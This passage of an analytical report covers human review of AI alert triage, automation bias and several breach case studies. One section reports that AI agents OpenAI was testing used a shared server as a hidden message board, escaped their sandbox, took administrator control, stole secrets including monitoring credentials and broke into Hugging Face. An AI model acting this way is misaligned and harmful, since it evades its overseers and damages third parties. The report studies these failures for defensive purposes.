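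Investigators also have to limit what they read. They should start with the copied files and the work account, and open private messages only if they have a specific reason. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages and dismissed him. It said the Romanian courts had failed to establish whether the employer had warned him that it might read his messages, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method. An AI agent that can search every mailbox in seconds makes it much easier to search more than the investigation needs, so a person should approve each step that widens the search.

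The employer then has to tell the dispatcher what the allegation is and let them answer it before anyone decides. Under Britain's Acas code, which employment tribunals take into account, employers should hold this hearing, investigate properly and allow an appeal. Article 22 of the GDPR provides similar protection when software alone makes the decision. The hearing matters because the dispatcher may be the only person who can explain the copying.

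Britain's Post Office scandal shows what can happen when an organisation trusts software over the people it accuses. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, in cases that relied on the faulty Horizon accounting system. Many went to prison or lost their homes. The public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not AI, and people made every decision to prosecute. They dismissed the explanations of the accused because Horizon showed money missing. A company would make the same mistake if it had a manager accuse the dispatcher only because the tool flagged the copying.

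### Naming attackers, hitting back and calling the police

Most companies don't need to know who attacked them, except to check for sanctions, and a public guess can do harm. Attackers plant false clues. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained forged traces of a North Korean group, but the American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. Software that matches code against past attacks would have been especially likely to name the wrong group. FIRST's duty to reason from evidence suggests publishing the technical facts and naming the attacker only if the evidence is very strong. If a company wants to accuse a government, an executive should make the decision after consulting the company's own government.

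A company shouldn't break into the attacker's systems at all, whether software or a person makes the choice. American and British computer-crime laws contain no exception for victims. Attackers also use other people's machines. The PowerSchool attacker moved the stolen records to a rented server in Ukraine, and anyone who broke in to delete them could have damaged data belonging to the hosting firm's other customers or destroyed evidence. Copies may also have existed elsewhere. A victim can instead ask the police or the hosting firm to seize the server.

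Calling the police early usually makes sense. UnitedHealth contacted the FBI within hours of being attacked. Two months earlier, the FBI had offered more than 500 other ALPHV victims a tool to unlock their files, so a call can sometimes make a ransom unnecessary. The FBI advises against paying, but the company still makes the decision. Managers can approve the call in advance and let the incident lead make it. A call that names an employee could lead to an arrest, so it needs the same care as the accusation itself.

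### Which services come back first

After a large attack, engineers can rebuild only a few systems at a time. Technical dependencies determine part of the order, and software can work these out well. For example, the directory servers have to come first if nobody can log in without them. After that, restoring one group's systems sooner usually means another group has to wait longer.

UnitedHealth restored pharmacies first so that patients could get their medicines. By 7 March, 99% of the pharmacies that had used the network could process claims again. Payments to doctors and hospitals took longer, and at the start of May Change Healthcare was still processing them at only about 86% of the earlier level. The company partly made up for this by advancing more than $6.5 billion to medical providers, although Witty admitted that it had initially underestimated what some of them needed. The advances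 fit the *Menlo Report*'s principle of justice, which concerns who bears the burdens, because they helped the providers who had to wait with the cost of waiting.

At the freight company, a retailer that provides 30% of its revenue may demand its deliveries first and threaten to leave, while a small hospital waits for medicines. A sensible rule puts danger to life first, then customers who have no other carrier, and then money. Software could sort the bookings by that rule, but the booking system doesn't record that the hospital has three days' stock, or that one patient needs a drug tonight. Someone has to ring the hospital to find out, and then be free to change the order of deliveries.

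### Principles in advance, judgement on the night

A sceptic could say that frightened executives are badly placed to make these decisions. They have barely slept, the criminals have set a deadline, and paying with shareholders' money may keep an embarrassing story quiet. A fixed rule would avoid these problems, and if every victim refused to pay, extortion would stop being profitable.

A company's own rule does much less to deter criminals than a national ban might, because opportunists don't read their victims' policies before breaking in. Its main value is that people wrote it when they were calm. But a board that writes "never pay" while thinking about stolen addresses may not have considered a locked system that controls medicine deliveries. The board can avoid both problems by settling its principles beforehand and leaving a person to judge how they apply. For the freight company they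 might be:

- The company does not pay for a promise to delete or withhold data.
- It considers paying for a key only if someone's life or safety is in danger, its engineers can't restore the system in time, and the criminals have shown that the key works.
- A lawyer checks the sanctions and reporting rules before any payment.
- The chief executive decides, with the board's approval, after hearing the case against from a director who had no responsibility for the company's security.
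- The chief executive writes down the reasons the same day.

Under these principles, the company refuses Monday's demand. Suppose the intruder then posts a sample of the records, and a dispatcher recognises the address of a women's refuge. Publication is now far more dangerous than the board imagined, so the chief executive has to reconsider the decision. The intruder's promise is still no more reliable than before, so the company would do better to ring the refuge immediately and spend the money on moving anyone whose address is no longer safe.

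## How people err when they review AI verdicts

In most human review in a SOC, an analyst reads the software's verdict on an alert and accepts or rejects it, about 30 times a shift. Under the cost rule, this is worth doing only if the analyst catches enough of the software's mistakes without adding too many new ones.

Researchers studied this problem in factories and cockpits long before language models. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest. As *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) summarises her argument, automation makes skilled judgement more necessary, weakens it through disuse, and leaves people monitoring a machine, which they do poorly. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed later experiments in "Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation" (2010) and concluded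 that both experts and beginners check automation less when other tasks compete for their attention.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss something the software didn't flag. For example, an analyst might isolate a healthy laptop because the tool flagged it as infected, or overlook an intrusion because the tool raised no alarm. In the second case, she may never find out about the intrusion.

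In a simulated flying task, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* reports that those with the aid missed 55% of events when it failed and followed its wrong advice nearly every time. Reviews of software that advises doctors found a smaller effect, with wrong advice making a wrong decision 26% more likely.

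One cause of these errors is the effort needed to correct the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. In a SOC, an analyst may need only one click to agree that an alert is harmless but half an hour of searching to disagree.

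These figures may overstate the danger for trained analysts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. All four that didn't had experts working on tasks from their own field, while five of the other nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. In a military experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

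Practitioners still worry about over-reliance. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs and asked them to rate five risks of language models. Over-reliance came top in almost every interview, and a few people admitted that they don't always check the output. One manager said that when the tool works well for a while, analysts skip one review, then another, until the model is making decisions that nobody assigned to it. The interviews are testimony rather than measurement, but the manager's account describes a change over months that a one-hour experiment can't detect.

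### Fatigue and stress

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts, most of them false. In the invented SOC, fewer than 5% of escalations are real. If real attacks were as rare as in the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, each analyst would see one about every six or seven shifts.

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In "Rare items often missed in visual searches" (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in pictures resembling luggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading an alert isn't much like scanning a suitcase, so these rates won't apply directly, but an analyst who rarely sees a real attack also learns not to expect one.

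Automation bias and fatigue can both lead to missed attacks in triage. An analyst who trusts the tool too much may accept a wrong verdict of "harmless", while a tired analyst who distrusts it may dismiss a correct verdict of "malicious". Most of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted language models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. That protects against the model's misses, but it makes the fatigue worse.

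Stress also makes people concentrate on whatever seems most urgent and stop noticing the rest. In the standard example, from 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet were so absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light that they didn't notice the plane descending into the Everglades. The freight company's managers may well have done something similar when they spent an hour discussing the administrator account while the intruder copied customer records from the server. Software can help by watching everything else, provided someone reads its reports.

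### Losing the skill to disagree

An analyst can overrule a tool only if she could have investigated the alert herself. If software closes all the routine alerts, new analysts never learn from them and experienced ones get out of practice. Some practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed said that only experts can reliably spot a language model's mistakes, but others considered the models most useful to junior staff. One analyst expected SOCs to raise a generation that can't work without the models, and compared this with how few people can still read a paper map.

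The best evidence that this can happen comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues, followed doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have caused part of the fall, but the doctors were experienced and the fall happened within months.

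### Experiments with security tasks

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, tested 34 people on phishing emails and 24 on network traffic records. None was a professional analyst. Each person judged three emails or two network records alone, and the same number with a language model to consult. The model's answers were wrong 9% of the time and inconclusive 12% of the time on emails, and wrong 13% and inconclusive 31% of the time on network records.

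| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails caught | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| Phishing warnings that were right | 60% | 73% | 77% |
| Intrusions caught | 50% | 59% | 75% |
| Intrusion warnings that were right | 100% | 73% | 78% |

People and AI together caught more intrusions than either did alone, but everyone worked without the AI first, so practice may explain some of the gain. The AI alone caught every phishing email but raised many false alarms. When people reviewed its verdicts, they removed some of the false alarms but missed about 6% of the phishing emails.

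Across both tasks, participants used good advice to correct 28 wrong answers, ignored good advice 14 times, and abandoned a right answer because of bad advice 8 times. In the email task, firm wording made participants' odds of following the model nearly five times as high. The models, Llama 2 and GPT-4, date from 2023, so their error rates are out of date, but newer models can also word wrong answers firmly.

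A randomised trial gives stronger evidence, though Microsoft was testing its own product. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) compared analysts who used a Microsoft agent to sort reported emails with analysts who didn't. Those with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. They also spent 53% more time on malicious emails and did not simply approve the agent's malicious verdicts. That is reassuring about false alarms, but an intruder benefits from the opposite error, when the agent calls a malicious email harmless and the analyst agrees.

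*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how six experienced analysts at a university SOC used an AI assistant on 108 alerts during their ordinary work. Two of the researchers joined the SOC, built the assistant there and recorded how the analysts used it. The analysts kept at least some of the assistant's text in 91% of their reports, but their verdicts matched the assistant's in only 67%. When the assistant invented a suspicious web address, an analyst caught the mistake by asking where it had come from.

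These analysts were clearly reading what they signed, but when they disagreed with the assistant's verdict, they made it less serious in 34 cases and more serious in only two. The published counts also imply that they accepted all 38 of the assistant's "benign" verdicts.

Many of the downgrades were probably right. In 15 cases, for instance, the assistant was unsure about a kind of connection that students at the university often set up. But nobody checked the verdicts independently, so the study can't show whether any of the 38 was a missed attack. The analysts also chose which alerts to give the assistant and used it at their own risk. They might check less carefully if management had approved it.

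*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, a January 2026 study of how confidence scores affect triage, applied fixed rules to a public set of network records to represent analysts, rather than testing people. Its ordinary analyst escalates an alert if the detector gives at least a 50% chance of an attack. Its overtrusting analyst sees raw confidence scores and escalates only at 70% or above. Its well-informed analyst sees corrected scores and escalates at about 9%, because the study treats a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

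With one of the two detectors, the well-informed rule missed 77 attacks, compared with 27,400 for the ordinary rule, but it raised false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007. Most of the drop in missed attacks probably comes from the lower threshold, which a SOC could set without showing analysts any scores. The researchers designed a trial with 25 students and 15 practitioners but left it for future work.

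### A model in which full review misses more attacks

The September 2026 model that supplied figures for the cost rule is also a calculation. In *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, software flags 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events, and acts on everything it flags unless an analyst stops it. The analyst approves action on 90% of the real attacks and 5% of the harmless events that he reviews. The results follow from two formulas:

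attacks acted on = 98.4% × (share reviewed × 0.90 + share not reviewed)

harmless events acted on = 14.3% × (share reviewed × 0.05 + share not reviewed)

Raising the share reviewed from 12% to 100% lowers detection from 97.1% to 88.5% and cuts wrong actions from 12.6% to 0.7% of harmless events. The model assumes that 2% of events are attacks, so out of 10,000 events, full review would miss about 17 more attacks and prevent nearly 1,170 wrong actions.

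The model assumes that analysts recognise 90% of attacks, however many alerts they have to read. Nobody measured that figure, which is at the top of the range that Begimher and colleagues give for analysts under time pressure. If tired analysts recognised only 70% of attacks, full review would catch 69%.

In the model, the analyst can only cancel actions and never finds an attack that the software missed, so any analyst accuracy below 100% lowers detection. In Tariq and colleagues' intrusion task, people saw every record, including those the AI would have passed as normal, and detection rose. A SOC that has analysts check a sample of closed alerts, as Sophos did, can get some of that benefit.

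The model is also built on the assumptions that automatic actions always work and that analysts pick alerts to review at random. The paper acknowledges these limits and says it has no field data. It still concludes that the best amount of review lies between none and all, which its formulas don't support. Both are linear in the amount of review, so if each missed attack, wrong action and review carries a fixed penalty, the total penalty is almost always lowest when analysts review either nothing or everything. Partial review can be best if analysts tire as the queue grows, or if they read the most doubtful alerts first.

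### The British Library's blocked account

People can also look into a correct automatic action and undo it. The British Library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024), its own review of the ransomware attack it suffered in October 2023, gives this sequence:

- 11.29pm, 25 October: an intruder is on the network, and starts moving around it three minutes later.
- 12.21am: monitoring software blocks the suspicious activity.
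- 1.15am: the IT security manager receives the alert. He or she extends the block, which was due to expire, runs a vulnerability scan that finds nothing, and watches the logs.
- 7am: the manager escalates the incident to the infrastructure team.
- Later that day: the team studies the logs, sees nothing obviously malicious, resets the password and unblocks the account.
- 1.30am, 28 October: 440 gigabytes of data leave the network.

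The Library and its advisers now believe that the first intrusion was reconnaissance for the main attack. Staff mistakenly treated a lack of evidence as evidence that the account was safe. A vulnerability scan looks for weaknesses such as missing updates, so a clean result is little help in judging whether an intruder is already inside. Rhysida, the gang responsible, is also known for deleting logs. Automation bias doesn't explain the mistake, because the security manager improved on the software's response by extending the block, and staff ended up disagreeing with the software. Several of the AI agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested made the same mistake when their searches came back empty.

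Keeping the account blocked might not have prevented the attack, because the intruders' exact way in remains uncertain and the review doesn't establish that they returned through that account. *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025), from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says the attack escalated because an administrator account lacked multi-factor authentication, a second check besides the password. But staff had two days between the alert and the theft. The Library now recommends an in-depth security review after even the smallest sign of intrusion, and having outside experts on call. Its technology department was already overstretched, so outside experts might have changed the outcome.

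### Approval without the power to refuse

Some reviewers fail because they lack the time or authority to do the job well. If the invented SOC had one analyst on each eight-hour shift, that analyst would receive 70 escalations and have less than seven minutes for each, when a proper review takes 15. Understaffing of this kind, which also affected Capita, leads analysts to approve actions without really checking them. Analysts can also learn to approve by default if they have to wake a director to refuse an action, or if their manager counts how many alerts they close.

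"Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how blame for a system's failure often falls on a person who had little power to control the system. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone because he or she absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public blame fell heavily on the operators and pilots even though confusing automation had contributed.

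Suppose the freight company's night analyst approves the AI's mistaken decision to close an alert at 4am. It's the sixtieth verdict he has reviewed that shift, and the tool doesn't let him open the evidence. The company can then blame the breach on human error, even though the manager who set the staffing and bought the tool had far more control over the outcome. In interviews by Thurner and colleagues, one security chief asked, "If an LLM makes a mistake, who is responsible?" and listed the analyst, the manager, the security chief and the vendor. The interviews also suggest that people feel less accountable when they share a decision with AI, so an analyst may take less care over a decision he'll later have to answer for.

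This doesn't excuse every reviewer. An analyst who had 15 minutes, clear evidence and the authority to refuse should answer for ignoring that evidence. Investigators can't tell from a name on an approval how long the reviewer had, what was on the screen, or what would have happened if he had said no, so they need to find out.

### What helps reviewers

**Evidence before the verdict.** *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments outside security in which people over-relied on AI less when they made their own decision before seeing its recommendation. Adding an explanation to the verdict is less dependable, because it can increase over-reliance and helps mainly when checking the AI's answer is much easier than working it out from scratch.

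A triage tool could gather the logs, show them to the analyst, and reveal its verdict only after she has recorded hers. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) counted how often people changed their first triage judgement after reading an explanation. A SOC could keep the same count and check later which answer was right. Recording a verdict first adds minutes, which is acceptable when closing an alert about a critical server but not when isolating a laptop during a fast breakout.

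The evidence also has to be easy to check. Analysts at the university SOC hardly used the assistant while it reported its search results as text. After Banstola and colleagues added screenshots of the original sources, analysts' use of the assistant rose from 1.4% of all alerts in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. Other changes to the assistant contributed, and the figures measure use, not whether analysts made better decisions.

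Requiring analysts to write down a reason may reduce their errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick similarly found in "Accountability and automation bias" (2000) that people made fewer errors in a simulated flight task when they expected to answer for their accuracy. But analysts can use a reason written by the AI, and in 35 of the 108 university reports they copied its text word for word. It would be better to make them select the log entry that settled the question.

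**Fewer approvals.** When the hypothetical SOC's queue falls from 210 escalations a day to 30, a single analyst on each shift has time to read them all. A third of the 30 are real, so she no longer expects every alert to be false. Letting software isolate laptops without approval frees more time. The drawback is that people are left with only the hard decisions and no longer get practice on the easy ones they used to learn from.

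**Rotation.** Norman Mackworth's experiments for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s showed that people watching for rare signals start to miss more of them within about half an hour. European airports normally limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous viewing for this reason. Triage is more varied than watching a radar screen, so a SOC can probably give analysts longer turns, alternating with investigations or writing detection rules. Each handover risks losing something the last analyst knew, so handovers shouldn't happen in the middle of an incident.

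**Practice without AI.** The Polish colonoscopy study is a reason to practise without AI, but it didn't test whether practice restores the skill. In the short term, using AI may even teach people something. Participants in Tariq and colleagues' phishing task who began with the model later did better without it. But a half-hour session can't show what happens after two years. One of the university analysts was soon saying, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

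A SOC could withhold the AI's verdict on a few alerts each week and mix in staged attacks, as airports add fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. This would keep analysts in practice, make attacks less rare in their queue, and measure how many they miss. If an analyst catches all 30 attacks in a varied staged set, her true miss rate on attacks like those is probably below 10%, the rate that had to be assumed in the September model.

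## Alerts raised in time and acted on too late

Sometimes nobody looks at an alert in time, or the people who do look don't pass their findings to whoever has to decide. In three breaches with unusually detailed public records, software raised a correct alert days or weeks before the worst damage. The response then failed at a hand-off, where the alert should have passed from software to a person or from one person to another.

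### Capita: 58 hours in the queue

Capita is a British outsourcing company with about 34,500 employees, and one of its businesses runs pension schemes for hundreds of organisations. On the morning of Wednesday 22 March 2023, an employee's laptop downloaded a malicious file, probably from a booby-trapped website. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), in which Britain's data protection regulator explains its fine, gives this sequence:

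- 7.52am, 22 March: the intruder gains access through the laptop.
- 8am: Capita's EDR software detects the activity, and the SOC receives a high-priority alert.
- About 8.50am: another automated alert warns the SOC that it is missing its response target.
- 12.21pm: the intruder logs in to another machine with an administrator account.
- 1.06pm, 23 March: security software finds malware on the laptop decrypting saved passwords.
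- 6.07pm, 24 March: the SOC quarantines the laptop, 58 hours after the first alert.
- 5.26pm, 29 March: the intruder starts copying data, and takes nearly a terabyte by the end of the next day.
- 12.22am, 31 March: the intruder begins to install ransomware, and goes on to reset the passwords of 59,359 accounts.

The stolen records covered more than 6.6 million people. The regulator had planned to fine Capita £45 million but settled for £14 million after Capita admitted the failings, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025).

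The simplest hand-off, from the queue to an analyst, failed. The alert was in plain English, identified the laptop and pointed to a written procedure. Capita's software had given it the second-highest of four priority levels, and no alerts at the highest level were open that morning. But Capita often had only one analyst on each shift, although the ICO considers three typical for a company of its size.

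Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour. From November 2022 to March 2023, it managed between 19% and 29% each month. It told the regulator that its SOC had been dealing with far more alerts than usual, and high-priority alerts in March were twice their earlier average. But in December and January, when there were fewer alerts, the SOC responded to an even smaller share within an hour.

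Capita also objected that these were internal targets, set deliberately high, and that the ICO should not judge it by them. The ICO responded by looking up the targets of 16 other SOC services. For similar alerts, they ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over one hour, so Capita's target was typical.

The regulator blacked out the number of alerts Capita received, but a small overload can cause a delay this long. Suppose one analyst is always on duty, takes alerts in order and spends 15 minutes on each. The analyst can handle 96 alerts a day. If 120 arrive, the backlog grows by six hours of work every day, and after ten days a new alert waits 60 hours. The 8.50am warning couldn't help much because it went to the same SOC, which was already behind.

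Capita disputes that nothing happened for 58 hours. It says its EDR software stopped the malicious process immediately, and that the SOC raised a ticket for someone else to take the laptop off the network because it couldn't do so itself. The ICO found this hard to reconcile with Capita's earlier answers, and noted that the process had already run long enough to download two well-known intrusion tools, QakBot and Cobalt Strike. Criminals often use these before installing ransomware, so the ICO thought the software should have automatically raised the alert to the highest priority.

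It is uncertain whether quicker isolation would have prevented the theft. The ICO concluded that a response within an hour would have confined the attack to one laptop, and that a response within four hours would probably have done so too. The one-hour claim is convincing, but the four-hour claim is weaker because a response at four hours would have come only 21 minutes before the intruder's administrator login, and an intruder that close to an administrator account may already have reached other machines. Another cause of the theft was that Capita had not properly separated its administrator accounts from the rest of its network, a weakness that people had reported to it at least three times.

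For a decision as low-stakes as isolating one laptop, automatic action would clearly have been better than waiting for this SOC. But a single analyst with a short queue could also have been quick enough, because the intruder took more than four hours to get an administrator account, when the average breakout in 2025 took 29 minutes.

Capita had another chance to stop the intruder after it quarantined the laptop, because almost five days passed before any data was copied. The SOC's procedure called for staff to check how far the attack had spread, but the ICO couldn't establish whether anyone did. Staff had the user change passwords and run a virus scan. The scan was clean, so they put the laptop back on the network on 28 March. By then the intruder had held an administrator account for six days. Automatic isolation would not have corrected this mistake, because someone would still have had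 to check where else the intruder had been.

### R.R. Donnelley: a filter that kept back most of the evidence

At R.R. Donnelley, a Chicago company that prints and sends business communications, alerts went first to an outside security provider, which was supposed to review them and pass on the ones that mattered. The freight company's night-watch firm does the same job, and so does an AI triage tool.

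The SEC's *In the Matter of R.R. Donnelley & Sons Co* (2024), which settled the American regulator's case against the company, describes how the company's detection systems began to raise alerts about malware on 29 November 2021. The provider passed on three of them, warning clearly of signs of similar activity on several computers and a link to a wide phishing campaign. It also attached a magazine article explaining that criminals often used this malware for ransomware attacks.

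R.R. Donnelley's staff reviewed the three alerts but did not disconnect the affected machines or investigate further, partly because they were relying on the provider. The provider reviewed at least 20 related alerts and did not pass them on. Some showed the same malware on other computers, and others showed that the intruder had compromised a domain controller, a type of directory server, using malware publicly linked to a ransomware gang.

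About three weeks passed between the first alerts and any encryption or theft. The intruder then encrypted some of R.R. Donnelley's computers and copied 70 gigabytes of data, including data belonging to 29 of its 22,000 clients. The company began to respond only on 23 December, when another company with shared access to its network noticed strange internet traffic and told the chief information security officer. Staff then quickly shut down servers, so they were able to act once they understood the danger.

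R.R. Donnelley's provider didn't pass on the most serious evidence, and the company's staff didn't investigate what they had received. The SEC found that the staff who reviewed the provider's alerts had significant other duties and too little time for this one. The company's contract with the provider did not adequately set out which alerts should come first, and the company had no sufficient procedure for auditing the provider's decisions. Its policies were also unclear about who had the responsibility and authority to respond.

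Whether people or software filter the alerts makes little difference to the customer, who judges how serious an attack is from the alerts that get through. Three malware alerts look like a problem to deal with this week, but 23 alerts that include a domain controller look like an intruder taking over the network. R.R. Donnelley's staff could have looked up all the alerts, because their own systems had raised them. Analysts who are supposed to supervise an AI tool can usually look up the alerts it closed, too, but this doesn't help if they don't have time to do it.

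The case also exposes a weakness in how companies measure such filters. The provider passed on at most 13% of the known alerts about this attack, which is a very poor rate, but it succeeded if the measure is whether at least one alert from each attack got through. When AACT, the Sophos triage system, wrongly closed an alert, it nearly always passed on another from the same attack. That is reassuring only if the alerts that get through are enough for a reader to understand the attack. Buyers should ask which alerts a tool lets through as well as whether it lets any through.

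R.R. Donnelley paid $2.125 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2024). The SEC found disclosure failings and, more contentiously, a failure of accounting controls. American law requires listed companies to have accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that nobody gets access to company assets without management's authorisation. The SEC treated the computer network as one of those assets and poor handling of alerts as a failure of those controls.

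Two of the SEC's five commissioners rejected this theory in *Hey, look, there's a hoof cleaner!* (Peirce and Uyeda, 2024), which traced the provision to a 1973 auditing standard about business transactions. On their reading, it covers the controls that should stop an employee from wiring the company's cash to a fraudster, but not controls on the computer that sends the payment, because the company isn't exchanging the computer for anything. They warned that the SEC could use its broader reading to dictate cybersecurity practices to every listed company, and objected to stretching the law to punish the victim of a crime.

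The law firm Holland & Knight raised a related objection in *SEC Expands Scope of Internal Accounting Controls in Cybersecurity Breach Settlement* (2024). It wrote that the SEC had already argued in its case against the software company SolarWinds that accounting controls include controls on access to computers. The firm said the SEC was now extending accounting controls to a company's supervision of an outside provider's alert reviews, without explaining what that had to do with access to assets. A month after the R.R. Donnelley settlement, a federal judge in New York dismissed the accounting-controls claim against SolarWinds.

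The commissioners probably have the stronger legal argument. But they objected to the use of an accounting law, and in their statement they don't dispute the SEC's account of how the alerts were handled or its separate finding on disclosure. The ICO did not have this problem in the Capita case because it could rely on the GDPR's duty of appropriate security.

### OpenAI: an alert that staff read and explained

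The intruder in the third case was software that OpenAI itself was running. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, and it had several warnings. OpenAI sets them out in its technical report on the incident:

- Around 26 May: an internal team sees an agent using a shared software server as a message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet when they aren't allowed to.
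- 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alert about activity that looks like someone probing the research network. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym test and find that the agents are using the message board. On-call staff advise that the test doesn't need to stop.
- 5 July: after the server fails, another alert leads responders to discover that agents have taken administrator-level control of it. They take the server offline, rebuild it and block the weaknesses they have found.
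- 7 July: the hacking tests resume.
- 11 to 13 July: agents break into Hugging Face's systems.

Responders investigated the June alert and correctly identified where the activity came from, but they seem to have treated the explanation as a reason not to worry. That would be an easy mistake to make, because when a company is running a hacking test and its security tools detect hacking, the test is the obvious explanation. The hacking can still go beyond the test, though. Agents had obtained administrator access to the server the evening before the alert, and responders didn't discover this until 5 July.

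By then, one OpenAI team had seen the agents' message board in May, and responders had found it again in June. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board or how significant the agents' communication was. They therefore dealt with a compromised server, when the larger problem was a group of agents helping one another to get out. The repairs of 5 and 6 July fixed only part of the problem. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board running later that day.

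It is less clear whether anyone lacked the authority to stop the test. The report says on-call staff "advised" against stopping, so the decision may have belonged to someone else. OpenAI also plans to clarify who may pause or end such activity, which suggests this was unclear during the test. But the company doesn't describe anyone who wanted to stop the test and couldn't, so the evidence is much stronger for a failure of understanding than for a lack of authority.

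The cost rule would have favoured stopping the test. Suppose that stopping needlessly wastes £50,000 of computing and staff time, and that letting dangerous agents continue does £5 million of damage. With these invented figures, it is right to stop if the chance of danger is above about 1%. Other companies would bear most of the £5 million, so the people running a test can easily leave it out of their calculation.

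Stopping that one test might not have protected Hugging Face, though. OpenAI interrupted its hacking tests after the July alert and then restarted them with partial fixes. A pause in June would have helped only if someone had used it to find out what the agents were doing.

OpenAI responded much faster on 19 July, when its monitoring tool raised an alert at 12.03pm UTC about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 5.37pm. Five and a half hours is respectable for a person-led response to a confusing alert, but in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took full control of a machine underneath their test environment. The next day OpenAI found evidence that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. Three days earlier it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack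 had affected OpenAI's data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI puts it more mildly, conceding that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Nobody outside the company has published a review of how it handled those signals. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of May and June therefore comes from the company whose conduct is in question, though much of it is unflattering.

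### Hugging Face: good triage and a lost weekend

Hugging Face had to detect the same intrusion from the other side. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to AI triage, which uses language models to separate real signals from everyday noise. The system flagged the attack by connecting several signals, none of which revealed it alone. R.R. Donnelley's provider failed to make it possible for the company to connect signals in this way.

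The agents moved through several internal clusters of servers over a weekend, and Hugging Face says it detected the intrusion early the following week. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day, which suggests this didn't reliably happen before. It doesn't give the time of the first useful signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from the AI and how much from the wait for a person.

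noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) counts 17,600 actions by the intruder over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. At that pace, the intruder would take about 5,400 more actions if an alert waited from midnight on Saturday night until 9am on Monday.

Hugging Face then lost some time because commercial AI providers' safety filters blocked its analysts when they tried to use the models to examine the attack logs. The filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, a problem few response plans would have covered. The analysts switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own servers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the days it would usually have taken. The company recommends having such a model tested and ready before an incident.

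### Different causes need different repairs

The response to each of these alerts came late, but for different reasons. The table shows how well the published evidence supports each possible cause in the three main cases.

| Cause | Capita | R.R. Donnelley | OpenAI, May to July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody was free | Main cause: often one analyst on a shift | Contributed: reviewers had other significant duties | No evidence |
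| People trusted a filter too far | No evidence: the alert reached the SOC | Main cause: at least 20 related alerts stayed with the provider | No evidence |
| People didn't understand the significance | Contributed: staff seem to have treated it as a problem with one laptop | Contributed: staff had a ransomware warning and didn't investigate | Main cause: staff explained the alert but missed the danger |
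| Nobody present could stop it | Possible: Capita says the SOC had to raise a ticket | Possible: policies didn't make authority clear | Possible: OpenAI later decided to clarify who may stop a test |

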